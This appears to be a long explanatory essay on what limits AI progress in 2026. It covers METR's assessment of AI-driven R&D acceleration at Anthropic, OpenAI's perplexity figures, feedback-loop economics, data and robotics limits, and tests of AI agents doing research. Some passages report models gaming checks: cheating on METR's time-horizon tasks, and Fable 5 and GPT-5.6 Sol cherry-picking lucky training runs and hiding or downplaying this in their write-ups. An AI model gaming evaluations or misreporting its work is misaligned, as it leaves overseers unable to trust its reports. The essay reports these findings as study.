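AI coding tools now also use chips that researchers could use for other work. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run these tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Some work that was once limited by a shortage of programmers is therefore now limited by a shortage of chips.

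### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that something other than hardware is now speeding up progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

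METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave them figures on training, computing power and staff, and benchmark scores for models it had not released. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their main findings at length. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

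The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from all the evidence that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

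METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. On this simple reading, Anthropic without AI assistance would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

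Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster.

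METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. METR was asking whether any input would prevent further progress, so its finding is compatible with the shortages described above and with hardware being the binding constraint. A company can have enough chips to keep improving its models quickly and still improve them faster with more.

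### How far to trust the assessment

METR said it was not confident in its conclusion about the possible bottlenecks, and its understanding of them changed several times as new information came in. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. The earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models may have been exaggerated in a similar way. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

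The comparison also depends on the starting period. If progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. And the result relies heavily on a few unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the released ones could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

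Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

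NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. But they had little reason to want this result, and Mowshowitz says the team had not expected much acceleration. The 1.9-fold figure is fairly good evidence that the pace really changed. The 80% share is much weaker evidence, because it depends on a judgement about what would have happened without AI assistance, and readers can't see most of the grounds for that judgement.

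### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published figures, but only for pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict OpenAI's own code before any further training. He gave their log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

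| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The improvement was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In those years, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. The loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

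Pachocki calls this "a steep acceleration in 2026", which more compute alone would not normally produce. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the avoidable loss, so when compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall by less each year.

OpenAI explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. In a footnote, Pachocki attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Both explanations could be right, because the two companies may have used AI differently, and Anthropic's index also counts improvements made after pretraining. But OpenAI's account gives hardware a larger role. Part of the drop in 2026 may be a delayed effect of new data centres, if the company had put off larger pretraining runs until it had the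 chips.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artifact of how the company measured it. One reason for concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which are usually harder to predict. If Pachocki did not correct for this, the later models' scores look worse than they should, and the graph shows less progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than there was.

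That would make the slow years look too slow and the acceleration too sharp, but it would not explain the fall within 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also admits that it has little text for testing the models that was kept out of the training data. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that other companies can use the test, but a single score is not evidence about the change in pace.

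### Why compute still matters

METR's assessment is consistent with computing power still being important. METR was explaining why the speed of progress changed, and an input that keeps growing at its old rate can't explain that, however much it contributes each year.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year. If compute grows fourfold, the combined effect is the same as a 4 × 3 = 12-fold increase in compute at constant efficiency. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly with the logarithm of compute times efficiency, so for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, that product has to grow 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to improve about 28-fold.

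In this example, better methods account for the entire acceleration. But if compute stopped growing and efficiency still improved 28-fold a year, progress would slow by about 29%, because the logarithm of 4 is 29% of the logarithm of 112.

The real loss would probably be larger, because researchers need chips to find better methods and to run the AI assistants that help them. Some improvements also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. While *A* is smaller than *T*, better methods raise capability in proportion. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements have no effect until training compute increases.

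They also suggest why real methods might not be so limited. Researchers may have developed methods for large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed size.

### A feedback loop without more hardware

Cunningham and his colleagues built their model to find out when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining. If it happened, AI developers could keep accelerating progress on the chips they already have.

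The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more chips gives 0.6% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to chips is 0.6. A feedback loop consists of several such links, and multiplying their elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. In the main loop, more capable AI adds to research effort, the research makes training more efficient, and greater efficiency produces more capable AI. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

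return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The response of capability to efficiency, estimated from Epoch AI's data, is about 6.5, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the capabilities index.

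They had almost no evidence for the remaining link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be to keep the loop going. Each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Compounded over seven points, that would roughly triple research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again.

They roughly estimated the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI saved programmers any time. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by a factor of only about 1.9. Each round of the loop is therefore weaker than the last, and sustained acceleration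 would still need more people or more chips.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. With the 9% estimate, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so an outside boost to research effort leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large as the first, then a third 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. METR's finding that progress has doubled therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

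The 9% estimate is crude, as the researchers say. The true average may be lower, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them and a gain in programming is larger than the gain in research as a whole. But the figure is an average over more than a year, during which the effect of each point has probably been rising. Anthropic's employees reported twice as large a gain from the best internal model in October as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than about five points better, that doubling, taken at face value, would put the estimate above the threshold. METR's low opinion of such polls applies here too, but it would be rash to assume the figure is still 9%.

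Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that step becomes, training will still need at least half of the original compute. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the other step. Cunningham and his colleagues call this a growth spurt.

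They also describe a slower loop through hardware, in which companies earn more money from better AI, spend it on chips, and use the chips to build still better AI. This loop is already operating. By Patel's figures, Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while the computing power of a leading lab grows about threefold. Some of the money has gone into higher profit margins and higher chip prices, so computing power does not grow in proportion to revenue.

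### Can researchers replace experiments?

Most of these results depend on whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. If they can, AI labour could speed up research for a long time on a fixed stock of chips. If each new idea needs its own large experiment, the extra researchers will soon be waiting for computers. Hanson raised the same issue in 1998, when he asked Moravec for a formula relating discoveries to researchers and computing power in MIPS.

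Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, researchers and computers are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Above 1, either can largely replace the other, and below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits what the other can do. The table uses a standard formula to show what happens when labour increases and experiment compute stays the same, assuming that both start out equally important.

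| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 12 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 1.8 × | 2 × |
| 1 | 3.5 × | 10 × |
| 2 | 5 × | 30 × |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. At 1 or above, there is no upper limit.

In "Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?" (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace people with computers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how spending responded to changes in prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace people with computers will shift its spending heavily towards computers.

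They got opposite answers from two ways of measuring experiment compute. When they used the total amount, the elasticity was well above 1, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they allowed for the growth of the models themselves, it was close to zero. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, each one needs more compute as models grow, and a company may run fewer of them even with far more chips.

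Cunningham and his colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be. Researchers often test an idea on a small model first, and better methods let each test use less computing power, so the same chips can run more tests. But gains that depend on scale may not show up in small tests. Four companies over ten years also provide little data, especially since their salaries and computing budgets all rose together.

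In "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have since argued that direct tests are necessary. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

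The survey would be cheap, but its results would be hard to interpret. Under the table's assumptions, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. Few managers could judge their own work precisely enough to tell these figures apart. The differences become obvious only when one input grows far more than the other.

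AI assistance may already have caused such a change at Anthropic. If its staff really did 12 times as much work and the company moved only about twice as fast, the table would suggest an elasticity near 0.5 and a serious shortage of experiment compute. But if they did only four times as much work, an elasticity of 1 would also double the company's speed, and there would be no fixed limit on further speedup.

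## What computing power does not supply

Bostrom listed three things that a brain-like AI would need besides powerful hardware: suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought the brain probably used very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that scientists were close to knowing them. He called the architecture "a more serious problem". He thought sensory input would be easy to provide, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply it in 1997. Robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the machine act on its surroundings.

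He got the difficulties nearly the wrong way round. Architecture has caused the least trouble, and the hard part has been giving machines the right experience to learn from. A camera provides plenty of input, but no measure of whether the machine's last action was any good.

### Architecture and learning rules

Bostrom worried that each human ability might depend on its own inborn wiring, which programmers would have to copy by hand. He thought the evidence was mostly against this. When researchers rerouted visual nerves in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can take on another's function, evolution can't have wired in much beforehand.

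Whales have larger cortices than people but no abstract language, so a large cortex is not enough to produce it. Bostrom suggested that the difference between whales and people might be quite simple, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

AI developers have since found something similar to the result of the ferret experiment. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, but with small changes it also works on images, sound and protein sequences. More computing power can even make up for a worse architecture. Gundlach's group extrapolated that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute to match a transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

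Bostrom was roughly right about the number of learning rules, but not about which ones. He expected that Hebbian learning would need to be supplemented with learning from reward. Developers instead use backpropagation, first in pretraining and then in training by trial and error. Both stages need huge numbers of examples and normally end before developers release the model.

### The supply of text

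A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. Language models learn from vastly more.

| Learner or source | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child, first 12 years | 24 to 84 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens |
| Usable public text written by people | about 300 trillion tokens |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 had more than 100,000 times as much language to learn from as a twelve-year-old.

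People learn language from much less material than current models need, and nobody knows exactly how. Children also receive visual data, but this narrows the gap less than its volume suggests. By Moravec's figures for the retina, one eye sends about 10 million signals a second to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so one eye has sent about 6 × 10^14 signals, 40 times the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text. But what the eye sees changes little from moment to moment, and children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason.

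The last row of the table is an estimate that Epoch AI made in 2024, after allowing for the quality of the text and for using it more than once. Developers who follow DeepMind's advice increase the amount of text as fast as the size of the network, so the text they need grows with the square root of compute. Llama 3.1-405B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. From there, the limit is not hard to work out:

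- 300 trillion ÷ 15 trillion = 20 times as much text
- 20 × 20 = 400 times as much compute
- 400 × 3.8 × 10^25 ≈ 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

That is only about 15 times the training compute of the strongest models of 2026. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, developers will reach the limit in about two years. Epoch AI estimated the stock of text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, so they could reach it almost immediately or in nearly four years. They would also reach it later if companies keep shifting compute to other kinds of training.

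Better methods may postpone a shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data among the possible obstacles to progress, but they also cite an argument by Ho's group that most improvements in algorithms have been "data-augmenting", meaning that they let a model learn more from each token. Doubling what a model learns from each token has the same effect as doubling the amount of text. On this view, developers can avoid running out of data as long as they keep finding such improvements.

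A harder problem is that people don't write everything down. The web has many finished proofs and working programs, but few records of the failed attempts that came before them. Much of what an experienced nurse or engineer knows has never been in any document. More computing power can extract more from the existing text, but it can't recover knowledge that nobody put there.

### Making more data

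Developers therefore make their own data. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* defines synthetic data as any training data that comes partly from another AI model. In distillation, for example, a strong model writes answers and a smaller one learns to imitate them. A model can also rewrite a difficult text in several ways, or attempt a problem a hundred times so that developers can keep the correct solutions.

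Rewriting a text makes its content easier for a model to learn but adds no facts. Distillation passes on the stronger model's knowledge along with its mistakes. If developers train each model on the unfiltered output of the previous one, the models get worse over time, losing rare facts and unusual phrasings first.

Checking a model's solutions and keeping only the correct ones adds information that the model did not have. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won. In fields with a reliable check of this kind, developers can use more computing power to produce more useful data. In other fields, the lack of such a check limits how much useful data they can produce.

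### Why checkable answers help

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer takes very little work. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer marks each attempt, and the training program makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Extra chips allow more attempts.

Progress in these subjects has been fast. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. The company's Fable 5 scored 88% within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

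Reinforcement learning wastes a great deal of computation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model usually gets only a single score for each attempt. If the score is just pass or fail, it carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, the average is about 0.08 bits. The score also doesn't show which of thousands of steps caused a failure, whereas in pretraining the model gets a correction for every token. If a problem is so hard that no attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from it.

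Their remedy uses the error messages that many programs already produce. The model processes its failed attempt again, this time with the error message, and its revised predictions become the training target. A single failure can then provide a correction for every token. This improvement in method allows more learning from the same chips, and Epoch AI later used it to test whether AI models could invent something comparable.

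A model may also learn to pass easy-to-run checks without doing the task. METR ran into this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
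|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer who trains a model against a faulty check has the same problem on a larger scale, because more computing power gives the model more chances to find the fault.

### Work without an answer key

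Much valuable work has no quick or easy check. A company may need years to find out whether its strategy was good, and even then it can't repeat those years with a different strategy. Developers can use another AI model to grade such work against a list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to earn higher grades without doing better work.

Some evidence suggests that models are weaker here. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

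OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that more than checkability affects how well AI agents do a task. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Code is easier to check than communication, yet the agents did worse at it. The tasks may simply differ in difficulty, though, and a slightly poor summary is easier to accept than a program that crashes.

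People who expect the problem to shrink can point out that reasoning a model learned on mathematics also helps it plan a project or find a flaw in a legal argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that METR's time horizons grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. But METR measured these horizons mainly on software tasks that a computer can mark, so they are much better evidence about programming than about strategy.

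A harder limit is the time some feedback takes, which no chip can shorten. A faster computer may help design a drug, but patients still have to take it for months before doctors know whether it works.

### Robots

The robot limbs Bostrom suggested would have let a machine act, but robots gather experience slowly in almost everything they do because physical actions take time. If picking up an object takes a minute, one robot can try 1,440 times a day and a thousand robots can try about 1.4 million times. Robots also break things, including themselves, and somebody has to put the objects back. By contrast, a program learning a computer game can play at many times normal speed, and its developers can run thousands of copies on hardware they already have.

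Robotics has no equivalent of the web either. People have uploaded an enormous amount of video, but a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or which muscles moved. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled their recordings and got a little over a million examples of robots performing tasks. That was a large collection for robotics, but tiny compared with the text that language models learn from.

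Simulation is the main way to use computing power in place of training on physical robots. It works well for walking, where the physics is fairly simple, and four-legged robots trained in a simulator have crossed rough ground. It works less well for cloth, food and cables, because small errors in the simulated friction or stretch lead to movements that fail in reality. More compute allows finer simulations, but somebody still has to measure how real materials behave.

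The best hope for robotics may be Moravec's from 1998, that a commercial industry would gather the data. A robot that does useful work earns the money for its own practice, and its maker can copy whatever it learns to the other robots. But the first robots have to be good enough to sell, and those that work in warehouses will learn little about kitchens. Robotics is therefore the field where a sudden abundance of chips would help least in the short run.

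### Learning on the job

A new employee is often not much use in the first week but very useful after a year. Most AI models don't improve this way because their weights stay fixed after training, so each new conversation starts from the same network.

One reason AI models don't keep learning from their conversations is that a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training it on something new tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which is too slow and expensive to do after every conversation. Separate weights for each customer would also take far more memory than the copies of one set that a company uses to serve millions of people. If the weights kept changing, safety tests done before release would no longer apply to the model in use.

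Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that the main thing AI models lack is the ability to keep learning from experience. He compared training them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and then leaves. The teacher can write better instructions for each new student, but nobody learns to play that way. Richard Sutton similarly thinks that a truly intelligent system has to learn from its own experience throughout its life, and that models trained mainly to imitate human text are the wrong starting point.

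For now, developers rely on longer memories within a task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can each take in about a million tokens at once, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. That is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At list prices, processing that much text with Astra costs $10 the first time and $1 when it is used again. The Rundown AI describes another workaround, experimental software from OpenAI that lets its Codex agent keep notes from one session to the next and search earlier ones.

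AI models have become much better at learning within a single session. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-6 Astra then came close to a perfect score. None of these models' weights changed during the games. But a game is short, and the rules of a real job are less tidy and change over the years, so these scores don't show how far notes and long memories can go in a job.

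Other researchers are trying to make lasting changes to the weights without damaging what the model already knows. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a 2026 paper, uses much the same method as Hübotter's group. A copy of the model that has just seen an example teaches a copy that hasn't. Because the lessons are in the model's own words, they disturb its other knowledge less than ordinary training does. In tests, one model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. This is encouraging, but learning a few skills is still far less than learning through years of work.

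A stranger possibility is to edit the weights directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* described an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators. GPT-6 Astra fixed a known fault in a small language model by changing some of its weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. But the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez of Oxford University thought Astra had probably learned the technique from published experiments by humans.

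Learning on the job may also matter less for AI than for people, because companies replace their models so often. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Developers can use what they learn from one model's failures to improve the next, and every copy of the new model then has the improvement, whereas a human profession has to train each new member from the beginning. Bostrom noted the advantage of copying in 1998, when he wrote that later AIs could load an earlier AI's weights and skip the training.

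This works for lessons that many customers share, but not for those particular to one office, such as which supplier always delivers late. Notes may be enough for such facts, but they are a poor substitute for judgement that comes from practice, and nobody has yet shown that bigger computers alone will produce that judgement. Once somebody has a safe method, more hardware would at least make it cheaper to train a separate copy for each customer.

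### Can AI invent better AI?

AI models might find the missing methods if they could do the research themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether they could. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI then compared their results with the method from Hübotter's group. The models had no internet access, and the method had come out too recently for either to know about it.

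Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%, which was no real improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% if the assessment ignored that its technique made training much slower. Sol's findings seem to have come from older methods it had already learned.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that came out best by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A human researcher would have to check everything such an assistant reported.

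Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still fell short of it. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

The test compared the models with a published success, and for every published success, many attempts by other people fail. An ordinary researcher with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no hint might also have achieved 15% or less. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a strong paper on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

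In another experiment, closer to ordinary research, a team from Princeton and other institutions gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, as R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reported. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but carried on with ideas that had clearly failed. Neither spent even half of its budget, and one stopped seven hours early, so a larger budget would not have helped. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual tests miss such weaknesses because they cover only narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify.

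### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is one of those narrow tasks, but human effort on it is unusually well documented. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Agents tend to make quick gains at first and then slow down, while people progress more steadily. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the two have made equal gains. The agent is better value only below that budget.

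METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models work on the March 2026 version of the program, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should have made it about 4% faster. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

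These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments also made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs, while METR left the contributors' modest spending on GPUs out of the cost of human work. The better agents would look roughly competitive on labour costs alone. But METR thought cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the agents' best results.

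The maintainer of the speedrun thought about 70% of the agents' changes were good enough to include, and especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found. But he described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the human contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". He and the other contributor had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. A full experiment takes two minutes, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be holding people back.

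Most of the speedrun's progress came from ideas that were not highly original, so its history doesn't support a contrast between human researchers who rely on brilliant ideas and agents that can't have any. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by originality. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a speed-up of about 21 times out of a total of 31. By origin, techniques taken from elsewhere gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations gave 3.0, and new inventions gave 1.6. The four records that credited an AI agent were all shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human ones. One of the four agents also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

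### How quickly the agents are improving

Newer models have overtaken METR's results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the best models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. In May 2026, agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat the human baseline on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents needed about 10,000 training runs.

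Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models on the same contest without internet access. The models started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
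| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

The models mostly tried the same ideas, none fundamentally new, but differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or treated a crash caused by their own mistake as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after changing something else. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that improved performance together, though each made it worse alone. The results are noisy because Prime Intellect ran each model only a few times and kept its best attempt. Still, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in Prime Intellect's test and achieved only 2% in Epoch AI's, so a model can be very good at improving a given metric and poor at inventing a method.

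The mathematical results make it hard to believe that AI models can't have original ideas. In August 2026, Swiss IT Magazine's *Nächstes OpenAI-Modell Astra hat 10 Mathematikprobleme gelöst* reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. The tokens for all ten would have cost about $2,000. People used the model to turn its arguments into papers, and it then wrote every proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

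Ideas in AI research are harder to test. A sound idea for a better training method can fail because of one badly chosen setting, and an idea can also seem to work by luck. METR notes that the value of a change to pretraining may not be clear until millions of dollars have been spent on training. Small tests can also miss the gains that depend on scale, which have mattered most in the past. People who expect human researchers to remain necessary can reasonably argue that experience and judgement matter most when each test is so expensive.

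OpenAI's researchers have become less sure of this. Pretraining researchers credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra to a person. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead for long.

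The trend favours that researcher's view, at least for ideas that can be tested with little computing power. If agents start to produce good ideas in large numbers, finding out which ones work on the largest models will take many chips.
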